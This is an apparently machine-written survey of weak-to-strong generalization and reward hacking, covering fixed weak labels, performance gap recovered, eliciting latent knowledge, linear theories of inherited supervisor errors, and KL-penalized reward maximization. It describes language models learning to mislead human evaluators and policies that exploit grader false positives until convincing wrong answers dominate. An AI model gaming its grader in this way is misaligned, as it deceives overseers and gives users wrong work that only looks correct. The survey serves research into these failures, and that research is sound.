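# Strong Models Trained by Weaker Supervisors: When They Learn the Intended Task and When They Exploit the Supervisor's Errors

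## The question and the terms it needs

Developers shape a language model largely by having something judge its work. People rate the model's answers, a second model scores them, or a program compares them with an answer key. The judge usually understands the task at least as well as the model. Researchers also study judges that understand the task less well than the model, because future models may produce work, such as very long and complicated programs, that no person can check reliably. The general problem of judging such work is called scalable oversight.

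Experiments in which weaker supervisors train stronger models have produced two findings that are hard to reconcile. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large language models on labels written by much smaller models, mistakes included, and the large models consistently ended up more accurate than the small ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, rewarded models for answers that scored well with automatic stand-ins for human evaluators. After this training, real people approved the models' answers more often, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. A strong model can therefore become more accurate than its supervisor, but it can also learn to exploit the supervisor's errors. The open question is which conditions lead to each result.

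### Fixed labels and rewards

The two findings come from different kinds of training. Burns and colleagues used fixed labels, and an experiment of that type runs as follows.

1. Researchers train a small model on true answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labels a fresh set of examples, and gets some of them wrong.
3. A larger model, the student, trains on those labels and never sees the true ones.
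4. For comparison, a second copy of the larger model trains on true answers. Its score is the ceiling.

If the student outperforms its supervisor, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization. The labels can be of many kinds. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for example, each label marks one of two responses as better. In every version, the labels exist before the student's training begins, so the student can't change which examples the supervisor got wrong.

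Training on rewards has no such fixed set. The model, now called the policy, writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives a small, clear example. At each step, the policy receives eight school-level maths problems and writes eight solutions to each. The grader is another language model, which stays unchanged throughout. It sees the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and Wang converts how strongly it favours "Yes, correct" over "No" into a reward between 0 and 1. For each problem, the training method, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of the eight solutions from each solution's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

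Suppose for simplicity that rewards are only 1 or 0 and the judge accepts four of the eight solutions. Each accepted solution, right or wrong, then gets a push of +1, and each rejected one gets a push of −1. In one of Wang's examples, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy derived all three numbers correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge nearly five times the policy's size gave this solution a reward of 0.82. A reward like that makes similar solutions a little more common, so the judge scores them more often, and if it misses the error again, the cycle continues, which cannot happen when a student trains on fixed labels.

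How far the cycle can run depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard training or selection pushes towards high reward. Researchers measure it by the number of training steps, the number of samples they pick the best from, or the KL distance, which tracks how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point.

Developers often use the two kinds of training in sequence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a set of outputs, a reward model learns to predict those judgments, and a policy then trains against the reward model. The reward model is the student in the first stage and the grader in the second, so the policy can exploit any human errors the reward model learned from its labels. A program can also be the grader. If it checks the output against a known answer or a test, the reward is called verifiable. Many experiments include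 a run with a verifiable reward to find out what the policy could have learned from a better grader.

### Scores and verdicts

For fixed labels the usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student scores 0 if it matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and below 0 if it does worse than its supervisor. PGR is unstable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the ceiling were 62%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy would change PGR by 0.5.

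PGR also depends on the starting point. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that a policy whose judge also read a critic's objections recovered about 45% of a performance gap. Their gap runs from 72.6%, the best accuracy the same policy reached without the critic, to 77.3%, its accuracy with a verifiable reward. The judge itself solves 66.7% of the validation problems. Measured from there, as the formula above requires, the recovery is about 76%. Both figures are correct, but they use different floors, so a reader comparing PGR values across papers has to check the floor each time.

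Rewards call for a different kind of bookkeeping, because there the thing to watch is the grader's verdicts. Take 100 answers from a policy, 60 of them right, with invented verdicts:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

True accuracy is 60%, measured against an answer key that neither the grader nor the policy has access to. The grader's approval rate is 66%. The 12 wrong answers the grader accepted are false positives, and the false-positive rate is their share of all 40 wrong answers, or 30%.

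If training continues until the grader approves 90 answers in 100, there are two possible explanations. The policy may have become perfect while the grader still accepts nine right answers in ten. Or the policy may still get 40 answers wrong but have learned to write them so that the grader accepts 36. Together with 54 of the 60 right answers, that also makes 90. In the second case, the false-positive rate has risen from 30% to 90% while accuracy has stayed at 60%. This is exploitation, a form of reward hacking in which approval rises because the policy produces more wrong answers that the grader accepts. The reward curve looks the same in both cases, so nearly all experiments that can detect exploitation use tasks with an answer key.

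A false-positive rate depends on how strict the grader is, and a grader that rejects everything has a rate of zero. Judge AUC doesn't depend on strictness. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In Wang's figures, each judge's threshold was set to accept 80% of right answers before training. A judge with an AUC of 0.873 then accepted 22% of wrong answers, and one with an AUC of 0.677 accepted 56%.

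### Four meanings of "weaker"

Papers on this subject call a supervisor weak for at least four different reasons, and a grader can be weaker than the policy in one respect but equal or better in another.

Parameter count, the number of adjustable values inside a model, is the easiest measure of a judge's weakness to report, but a poor one across model families. The smallest judge in Wang's experiment has 0.39 times as many parameters as the policy it grades, yet it solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, against 61% for the policy. It also separated the policy's right and wrong answers about as well as a judge of the policy's own size from an older model family (AUC 0.702 against 0.677). The other judges range from the policy's size to 16 times that size, so most of the experiment does not concern smaller graders.

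Accuracy at solving the task is closer to what people usually have in mind. Kenton and colleagues measured it by having their judge solve the maths problems itself, and it got 66.7% right. Although the policy was the larger model, it started out slightly less accurate than the judge and overtook it early in training.

General benchmark rankings are a looser substitute. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used them to pick judges for debates in which two copies of a stronger model argue for opposite answers. They argue that rankings capture capability broadly, including persuasiveness. But one judge chosen this way, GPT-5.2, picked the true statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate, so it was not very weak on those questions.

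A grader's job is discrimination, which means telling right answers from wrong ones. Skill at solving problems only partly predicts skill at this. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions. The two skills rose together on problems of medium difficulty, but better solvers were hardly better checkers on easy problems, and a threshold limited the benefit of solving skill on hard ones. A high multiple-choice score is also weak evidence that a model grades well. On two popular benchmarks, *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models chose among listed options far more accurately than they verified a given answer, and that verifying was about as hard as answering from scratch.

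A grader's discrimination also depends on which model wrote the answers. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers caught fewer of the errors that stronger models made. Wang's data are consistent with this. All four judges that graded both a 0.5-billion-parameter policy and a 1.5-billion-parameter one had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers, before any training on rewards. One judge's AUC dropped from 0.740 to 0.677. An AUC therefore applies to a particular judge and policy, and a value measured on one policy can overstate how well the judge discriminates when it grades a better one.

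Lastly, a supervisor can have less time or less information. The people who evaluated answers for Wen and colleagues had three minutes for a question about a long text or ten for a program, whereas the answer key came from people without a time limit. In some experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the judge and debaters are the same model, and the judge's only handicap is that it cannot read the text in question. Such handicaps do not have the same effects as a lack of skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) compared the two and found that debate helped judges who lacked the text, but gave mixed results on tasks where judge and debaters had the same information. Results for one kind of weakness therefore may not hold for another.

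### The same data, two models

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which predates most of these experiments, poses the same problem using a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes in camera footage and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted footage people like best. Some plans are too complicated for people to understand, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. That plan is a false positive in the terms used above, and the system finds it because it searches for good-looking footage.

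The predictor must represent the trick somewhere, or it could not have predicted the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output trained to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Its training data are people's answers about cases simple enough for them to understand. Two quite different reporters would do well on this data. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer.

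When the person who labelled the data was right, both reporters give the same answer, so training does not favour either. When the person was wrong, the translator gives the true answer and is marked wrong, while the simulator matches the label. If people label 1,000 cases and make 20 predictable errors, a perfect translator misses 20 labels and a perfect simulator misses none. Removing those 20 cases only makes their scores equal. To favour the translator, developers would need a true label for a case that the labeller gets wrong, but by assumption the labeller is their only source of labels.

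Christiano and colleagues consider labelling errors the easier half of the problem to solve and worry more about the tie. Their remedies for errors include penalizing the reporter only for answers that a person is confident are wrong, and making learning so efficient that errors hardly matter. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. Weak supervisors make errors far more often than that. The one in the PGR example mislabels 40 cases in 100. A student that simulated it perfectly would also score 60%, for a PGR of 0. The student that scored 75% must therefore have contradicted its supervisor on at least 15 questions in every 100.

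Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a model is trained to predict whether code is correct, using the verdicts of a human engineer who misses subtle bugs. They prove that if the engineer's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every "robustly capable" model ends up predicting the engineer's verdict. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some on harder code, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable model over another may still produce one that predicts the verdict.

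The theorem about learnable mistakes is consistent with what Burns and colleagues observed because it applies only to a "robustly capable" student, meaning one that is optimal under every possible change in the data. No real student meets that standard, and a student that has not learned its supervisor's pattern of mistakes cannot reproduce it on new questions. The truth may be easier for it to learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models could estimate whether their own answers were correct, and in which researchers recovered information about truth directly from a model's internal activity. Whether a student copies its supervisor then depends on whether the task or the mistakes are easier to learn. Burns and colleagues concede that their setup may understate the risk of copying, since a large model may have no ready-made features for a small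 model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well.

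## Theory of weak labels: which supervisor errors a student inherits

Simple mathematical models give an exact version of the idea that a student learns whichever is easier, the task or its supervisor's mistakes. In these models, the student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest.

For example, suppose the true values at x = −1, 0 and 1 lie on a straight line, and the student can only fit straight lines. If one supervisor's labels are off by +1, −2 and +1, the line that best fits them is still the true line, because the errors average to zero and have no upward or downward trend. Another supervisor's labels are off by +1, +1 and +2. Both supervisors' squared errors add up to 6, but the line that best fits the second set of labels is too high and has too large a slope, so the student's own squared errors add up to 5.83.

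### The identity for squared error

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) derives the general rule by splitting the supervisor's error into two parts. If f is the true function and the supervisor's labels are f + e, then e is the supervisor's error. Its average square over all inputs, |e|², is called the supervisor's risk. The student can represent only weighted sums of its own features. Training with squared loss finds the sum closest to the labels, just as dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane finds the closest point on the plane. P denotes this projection, and Q denotes what it leaves out. Pe and Qe are perpendicular, so |e|² = |Pe|² + |Qe|² by Pythagoras' theorem.

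1. On true labels the student learns Pf and misses Qf. Its risk is A = |Qf|², the lowest that its features allow.
2. On the supervisor's labels it learns Pf + Pe.
3. Its error is then Pe − Qf. These two parts are also perpendicular, so its risk is A + |Pe|².
4. Subtracting this from the supervisor's risk leaves a gain of |Qe|² − A.

The student gets rid of the errors it cannot represent, but it pays A for the parts of the truth that it cannot represent either. In an example from Li and Cai, the supervisor's risk is 5 and A is 2:

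| | 1 unit of error representable | 4 units representable |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's risk | 5 | 5 |
| Student's risk | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Gain | 2 | −1 |
| PGR, computed from risks | 0.67 | −0.33 |

Li and Cai state the example as an average over two equally likely errors, but the arithmetic is the same for a single error. In both columns the supervisor is weaker in the sense that the student would reach a risk of 2 if trained on true labels. The two supervisors are equally accurate, but one produces a student better than itself and the other produces a worse one. With these values of risk and A, the student's risk can be anywhere from 2 to 7.

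A supervisor's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to the quality of its student, and how unreliable depends on the supervisor's errors. Li and Cai simulated a set of supervisors and ranked them by accuracy and by the quality of their students. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when they had structure. They don't settle which case is closer to practice, but measuring how similar real models' errors are can help answer that.

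### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

The quantities in the identity depend on the unknown truth, but a developer can always measure the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this the misfit. If the student can represent the truth, A is zero and the student learns f + Pe, which differs from the supervisor's labels by Qe. The misfit is then |Qe|², which equals the gain.

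Charikar and colleagues prove a more general version in which the student's possible functions only have to form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two functions in the set is also in the set. The gain is then at least the misfit. The proof uses a triangle with the supervisor, the student and the truth at its corners. Training puts the student at the point of the set closest to the supervisor. The truth is also in the set, so the straight line from the student to the truth lies inside it. If the angle at the student's corner were below 90 degrees, a short step along this line would lead closer to the supervisor, which is impossible because the student is already at the closest point. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the supervisor's risk is at least the student's risk plus the misfit.

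This proof does not require the supervisor to be weak. "Strong" means only that the student's features can express the true function, which the number of parameters does not determine. Charikar and colleagues found that when training data were scarce, a less expressive model could have better features and therefore count as the strong one. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

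The misfit matches the gain only when A is small. Charikar and colleagues add an error term proportional to the square root of ε to allow for a student that misses the truth by a small amount ε. When A is larger, the misfit can be a misleading measure of the gain. In the example with A = 2, the misfit also includes the part of the truth that the student fails to represent. If that part is uncorrelated with the supervisor's error, the misfit is 6 where the gain is 2, and 3 where the gain is −1. In the second case, the student disagrees substantially with its supervisor but is less accurate.

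A large gain is also the wrong goal, as Li and Cai point out. When A = 0, a supervisor with 1 unit of representable error and 9 units of unrepresentable error yields a gain of 9 and a student with a risk of 1. A supervisor with half a unit of error, all of it representable, yields no gain, but its student has a risk of only 0.5.

### What unlabeled data cannot settle

A developer with several possible supervisors might hope to compare them without true labels, by seeing where they agree or by training a student on each. Li and Cai prove that no such procedure works in general. In their example, each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v, and supervisor 2 answers −2u + z − v. The truth is either ½u + v or exactly the opposite. Whichever it is, the developer sees the same inputs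 and the same answers, and trains the same two students. The risks, however, are very different:

| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |

If the truth is ½u + v, supervisor 1 is the better teacher and is more accurate than its own student. If the truth is the opposite, supervisor 1 is the worse teacher and its student is more accurate than it is. More unlabeled inputs don't help distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same observations.

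One true label would be enough to decide between the two candidate truths in this example, since they have opposite signs on every input. More candidates require more labels, but the number stays moderate. Li and Cai show that when a developer uses n true labels to choose the best blend of m supervisors, the expected loss from choosing imperfectly is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, however many features the student has. With five supervisors and true labels whose squared size averages at most 1 at every input, 400 labels keep that loss to at most 0.01.

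Deciding whether each student will beat its supervisor is a separate problem. The number of true labels needed depends mainly on how close the two are in performance, and halving the gap quadruples it. In simulations that allowed a 10% chance of any wrong decision, two unrelated comparisons took 175 true labels, and 256 comparisons took 749.

By these counts, a few hundred true labels from another source could be enough to choose a supervisor, at least for linear students. That would make the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed, in which the labeller is the only source of labels, easier. But the true labels have to come from the same kind of task, and for work that no person can check, even a few hundred may be impossible to get.

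### Students that could copy every error

The identity implies that a student able to represent everything will copy its supervisor exactly, because A and |Qe|² are both zero. A large language model trained on a much smaller one's labels is probably close to this case, yet the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments outperformed their supervisors. Researchers have therefore looked for reasons why training might not produce an exact copy.

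A student may avoid some of its supervisor's errors because correct labels can outnumber wrong ones among similar examples. According to *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025), Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) theorize that a stronger model groups examples into better neighbourhoods and averages the weak labels within each. Suppose a student treats ten wordings of a question as nearly identical and has to answer them all alike. If its supervisor labels eight correctly, the student fits the labels best by answering all ten correctly. If the supervisor instead gets eight wrong, the student will get all ten wrong. The argument therefore covers scattered mistakes but not a misconception that affects a whole group of similar questions.

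Early stopping can limit the errors a student inherits because the student may learn the truth before it learns the supervisor's errors. In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero learns fastest along directions in which the inputs vary a lot. After time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of what the labels contain along a direction with variance λ. At t = 5, that fraction is 99% for a variance of 1 but only 5% for a variance of 0.01. If most of the truth lies in high-variance directions and most of the supervisor's error in low-variance ones, a student that stops at t = 5 has learned most of the truth and little of the error, but it would learn the error too if training continued.

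Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind for two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The supervisor is optimally trained but weaker than the student because its network is much narrower. According to Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student needs early stopping to succeed in this setting.

Moniri and Hassani study regularization, which discourages a model from fitting its data too closely. Supervisor and student are linear models with the same features, and both are trained with a ridge penalty, which penalizes large coefficients. The best penalty for the supervisor is the variance of its label noise times the number of features per label. With 200 features, 400 labels and a noise variance of 0.5, that is 0.25. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above this value, the student never does better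 than the supervisor. If it is lower, the supervisor has fitted some of its noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of it. A student with more labels than features beats the supervisor as long as its penalty is small enough. With fewer labels than features, the student's penalty has to fall within a certain range, and sometimes no value works.

The supervisor in this model has the same capacity as the student, and its only flaw is bad tuning. A well-tuned supervisor would already make the best possible use of its labels, so the student can improve on the supervisor only by correcting the tuning. But a student with a different kind of penalty, better suited to the task, can outperform even a well-tuned supervisor.

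The simple identity also fails under penalties and early stopping, because they shrink a student's answers. In an example from Li and Cai, the truth is 1 and the student always answers half its label. Given the correct label, it answers ½, for a squared error of ¼. If the supervisor wrongly gives the label 2, the student answers 1, which is correct. For students like this, A is no longer a floor, because a supervisor's error can cancel the student's own bias.

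### Too few weak labels, and too many

A student can also fit every weak label exactly, mistakes included, and still predict well on new inputs. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. In Wu and Sahai's model, the student has many more features than labels and picks the fit with the smallest coefficients. That fit spreads the supervisor's mistakes thinly over a huge number of features, where they have little effect on a new input, while the evidence for the truth accumulates in a single direction. The student's accuracy depends only on the ratio r of accumulated signal to leftover noise:

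accuracy = ½ + arctan(r)/π

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%.

The supervisor has only some of the student's features, and the true direction is less prominent in them. Its accuracy approaches 50% as the problem grows. Although the student could copy the supervisor perfectly, Wu and Sahai prove that the student's accuracy approaches 100% if it has enough weak labels. With too few, it approaches 50%, like the supervisor's. The sharp switch between these outcomes depends on the labels following one especially prominent feature. In small simulations with 50 true labels, accuracy rose gradually instead.

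Adding more weak labels eventually stops helping. The theorem sets an upper limit on their number, and Wu and Sahai expect but do not prove that the student will imitate its supervisor once labels far outnumber features.

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) prove such a limit in a model where the student has no advantage over the supervisor. Both are linear models with the same features and the same training rule, without a penalty or early stopping. The supervisor learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's answers on fresh inputs. If the student has at least as many labels as there are dimensions, it reproduces the supervisor exactly and gains nothing. With fewer labels, it keeps only the part of the supervisor's solution that lies in the directions its inputs span. On average it keeps more of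 the high-variance directions, which in this setting can mean keeping more signal than noise.

How many labels the student needs depends on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. Zeinalpour and Najafi let the i-th direction have variance i^(−α) and consider the limit of many dimensions, with the ratio of labels to dimensions fixed below one. For α between 1 and 2, the student improves on its supervisor at any such ratio. For α between 2 and about 2.4, it improves only if the ratio exceeds a threshold, and below that threshold it does worse than its supervisor.

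This result is compatible with Wu and Sahai's model, in which a student with only its supervisor's features cannot improve from guessing to near-perfect accuracy. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove only that the error falls, which it can do because the supervisor had fitted noise. The supervisor in their model is no less capable than the student, so the result is little evidence about whether a person could supervise a more capable system. It does show that a gain alone is not evidence that the student had knowledge its supervisor lacked.

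Even when Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the supervisor, the student copied the supervisor exactly if its labels and its features each outnumbered the dimensions. They also cite Busbridge and colleagues (2025), whose experiments found that language models stopped outperforming their teachers when trained on enough teacher-labelled examples, even with a wide gap in capacity. If this holds generally, comparisons between experiments should account for the size of the weak dataset, because a student that beats its supervisor after training on a small dataset might only match it after training on a large one.

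### Pretraining that already holds the features

These mechanisms don't require the student to have any prior knowledge of the task. For language models, however, many researchers favour an explanation that does, in which the weak labels mostly determine which of its existing abilities the student uses. Two papers from May 2026 analyse models of this process.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the correct answer is a curved function of the input's position along a single hidden direction. With 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction has a correlation of only about 0.01 with the hidden one. From that start, training on a hard enough function makes almost no progress, even with true labels, and the student ends up worse than an imperfect but informative supervisor. In the paper's model, pretraining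 provides a starting direction much closer to the hidden one.

From there, weak labels pull the student towards the truth. Yao and colleagues show that the pull is at least μD² − φD, where D is the student's distance from the truth, μ describes the shape of the task and φ describes the supervisor's bias. This bound is positive as long as D exceeds φ/μ, so the student improves at first and then levels off. They prove this only for a small region around the truth, with a worst-case radius between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees for the three functions they worked out. In simulations, the student succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

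This inequality alone does not guarantee that the student ends up closer to the truth than its supervisor. If the student copied the supervisor exactly, the weak labels would exert no pull, and setting the pull to zero shows that a supervisor inside the region is also within φ/μ of the truth. A supervisor outside the region is farther from the truth than the student was at the start, so in that case pretraining put the student ahead.

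Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints did not outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly as pretraining went on. This supports the view that pretraining matters for real models, whatever the mechanism.

The other paper, *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026), studies two-layer networks that learn a reward made up of several tasks. The supervisor is a smaller network that has specialized in one of the tasks. Pretraining gives the student a group of s dimensions that contains the right direction for this task, but not the direction itself. Awano and Suzuki prove that the student finds the direction in roughly s^1.5 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, however many dimensions the full input has. For s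 = 100, that is about 1,000 steps. The student also keeps what it has learned about the other tasks.

Awano and Suzuki acknowledge, however, that the student's error in locating the direction cannot fall below a level that includes the supervisor's error. The theorem therefore shows that a student can efficiently learn a skill from a fairly good specialist, but not that it can surpass the specialist. They also prove that ordinary fine-tuning on the true reward can make the student forget related tasks. But their comparison changes the inputs as well as the labels, so the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning may not come from the weak labels.

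### How far the theorems reach

Most of these results concern linear models or two-layer networks. They apply most directly to a language model when fine-tuning trains only its last layer, or changes the weights so little that the model behaves almost linearly. Moniri and Hassani note that Burns and colleagues obtained larger gains when they fine-tuned the whole model. The linear theories therefore leave out part of the effect.

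Squared loss is a less serious restriction. Later work has extended the link between misfit and gain to other losses, and Wu and Sahai treat classification directly. Li and Cai's results on choosing between supervisors still depend on squared loss, and all their experiments use synthetic data. Even so, how much a supervisor's mistakes matter probably depends, in general, on the student as well as on the number of mistakes. Nobody can yet tell, for a large language model, which of its supervisor's mistakes belong to Pe and which to Qe.

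The assumption about inputs is harder to relax. Every risk in the identity is an average over a distribution of inputs that stays the same throughout training. This is true even for Awano and Suzuki, whose student supplies its own inputs, because it draws them from a distribution that pretraining fixed. An error of size 10 on one input in 10,000 adds 0.01 to the supervisor's risk and at most 0.01 to that of a student that projects. A policy that writes its own outputs can make such inputs common, and then these figures no longer hold.

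## Theory of reward maximization: which grader errors grow

A policy trained on rewards moves towards the answers that score highest, so the grader's average error matters less than whether the highest-scoring answers the policy can reach are correct. A grader can make many mistakes on other answers without doing lasting harm. But if it gives its highest scores to some kind of wrong answer, that kind can eventually make up most of the policy's answers, even if it was very rare at first.

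### Reward with a KL penalty

A policy that maximized reward alone would end up giving only its top-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured people's preferences exactly. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For a single prompt, the policy then maximizes

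average reward − (1/k) × KL distance

Here k is the optimization pressure, and a larger k means a weaker penalty. If p₀(y) is the starting probability of output y and p(y) is its probability after training, the KL distance is the sum of p(y) × log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over all outputs. *EXACT* (2026) derives the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier, which amounts to the following argument.

1. Adding a little probability to output y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − (1/k) × (log(p(y)/p₀(y)) + 1), where r(y) is the output's reward.
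2. At the optimum, this rate is the same for every output. Otherwise, shifting probability from an output with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the objective.
3. Calling the common rate c and solving for p(y) gives p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(k × r(y)) × exp(−kc − 1).
4. The last factor is the same for every output, so it only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Training to the optimum therefore multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(k × reward), then rescales the results so they sum to 1. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from a reward model or from a check against known answers. However, practical methods such as GRPO only approximate this objective.

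As k rises, an output becomes more likely exactly when its reward is above the policy's current average. The average reward never falls, because it grows at a rate equal to the variance of the rewards. In the limit, all the probability goes to the highest-scoring of the outputs the starting policy could produce. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also gives this result.

### A rare error that takes over

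Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answers to a question, and the reward is the probability that the grader accepts the answer. When training starts, 60% of its answers are correct, with a reward of 0.90. Another 39.9% are ordinary wrong answers, with a reward of 0.30, and the remaining 0.1% are convincing wrong answers, with a reward of 0.99.

At k = 10, the weights are 0.6 × e⁹ = 4,862 for correct answers, 0.399 × e³ = 8 for ordinary wrong ones and 0.001 × e^9.9 = 20 for convincing wrong ones. Dividing each by their sum, 4,890, gives the second row of the table.

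| k | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Convincing wrong | Average reward | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.661 | 0 |
| 10 | 99.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.899 | 0.5 |
| 71 | 50.2% | under 0.1% | 49.8% | 0.945 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 6.9% | under 0.1% | 93.1% | 0.984 | 6.2 |

Correct answers start out 600 times as common as convincing wrong ones. Each unit of k shrinks that ratio by a factor of e^0.09, or about 1.09, so the two are equally common when 0.09k = log 600, at k ≈ 71. Accuracy starts to fall much earlier, after peaking at 99.5% when k is about 11.4. At that point the average reward passes 0.90 and correct answers begin to score below average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls such a turning point the hacking threshold. A developer who watched only the reward would not notice it.

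This grader looks good when measured on the starting policy. Its AUC is 0.9975, because correct answers outscore 399 of every 400 wrong ones. In 1,000 verdicts it makes about 181 mistakes: it accepts 120 ordinary wrong answers, rejects 60 correct ones and accepts one convincing wrong one. If those verdicts were used as fixed labels, the convincing wrong answer would account for about half a percent of the errors. Under maximization, accepted ordinary wrong answers almost disappear and accepted convincing ones become more common, reaching about 922 in every 1,000 outputs at k = 100.

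The AUC also changes during training, although the grader doesn't. At k = 10, it has dropped to 0.29 because training has removed most of the wrong answers that the grader ranked correctly. The false-positive rate has risen from 30% to 79% for the same reason. Yet accuracy is close to its peak, and accepted wrong answers make up under 0.5% of all outputs, down from 12%. A falling AUC or a rising false-positive rate during training therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is exploiting the grader.

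If the grader's reward for convincing wrong answers is 0.85 instead of 0.99, it still accepts most of them, but correct answers now score highest. Accuracy is then 99.7% at k = 10 and above 99.99% at k = 100, and no amount of pressure reverses this. Even a very poor grader can score correct answers highest. One that accepts every correct answer with probability 0.60 and every wrong one with probability 0.50 makes 440 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts on the starting policy. This grader needs more pressure to produce high accuracy, with only 80% at k = 10. At k = 100, accuracy is above 99.9%, compared with 7% for the grader that makes 181 mistakes.

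A reversal doesn't require training either. If the developer samples n answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, the result is correct when the sample contains at least one correct answer and no convincing wrong one. The probability of this is 0.999ⁿ − 0.399ⁿ, which is 97% for n = 4, 99% for n = 8 and 50% for n = 693. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), earlier analyses of this kind of selection derived the tradeoff between reward and KL distance, but gave no guarantee about quality when the estimated reward differs from the true one.

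A high overall correlation between reward and truth does not prevent reward hacking. In the example, the correlation starts at 0.997. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found reward hacking in simulated environments even though proxy and true rewards were strongly positively correlated in most cases. Its proxies were misspecified reward functions, not weaker models.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if one policy can have a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward. If every randomized policy is allowed, every proxy is hackable unless it or the true reward is constant. The repaired grader is hackable because a policy that gives only convincing wrong answers averages 0.85, while one that is correct 80% of the time and otherwise gives ordinary wrong answers averages 0.78. But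 maximization with a KL penalty never leads from the starting policy to the one that gives only convincing wrong answers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that hackability in this sense doesn't show whether training will produce a good or bad policy.

### When the KL penalty protects true reward

In the example, exploitation requires a large KL distance. The policy is almost perfect at a distance of 0.5, and nearly everything goes wrong only at about 6. A developer might therefore avoid the problem by keeping the distance small, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if rewards have no upper limit.

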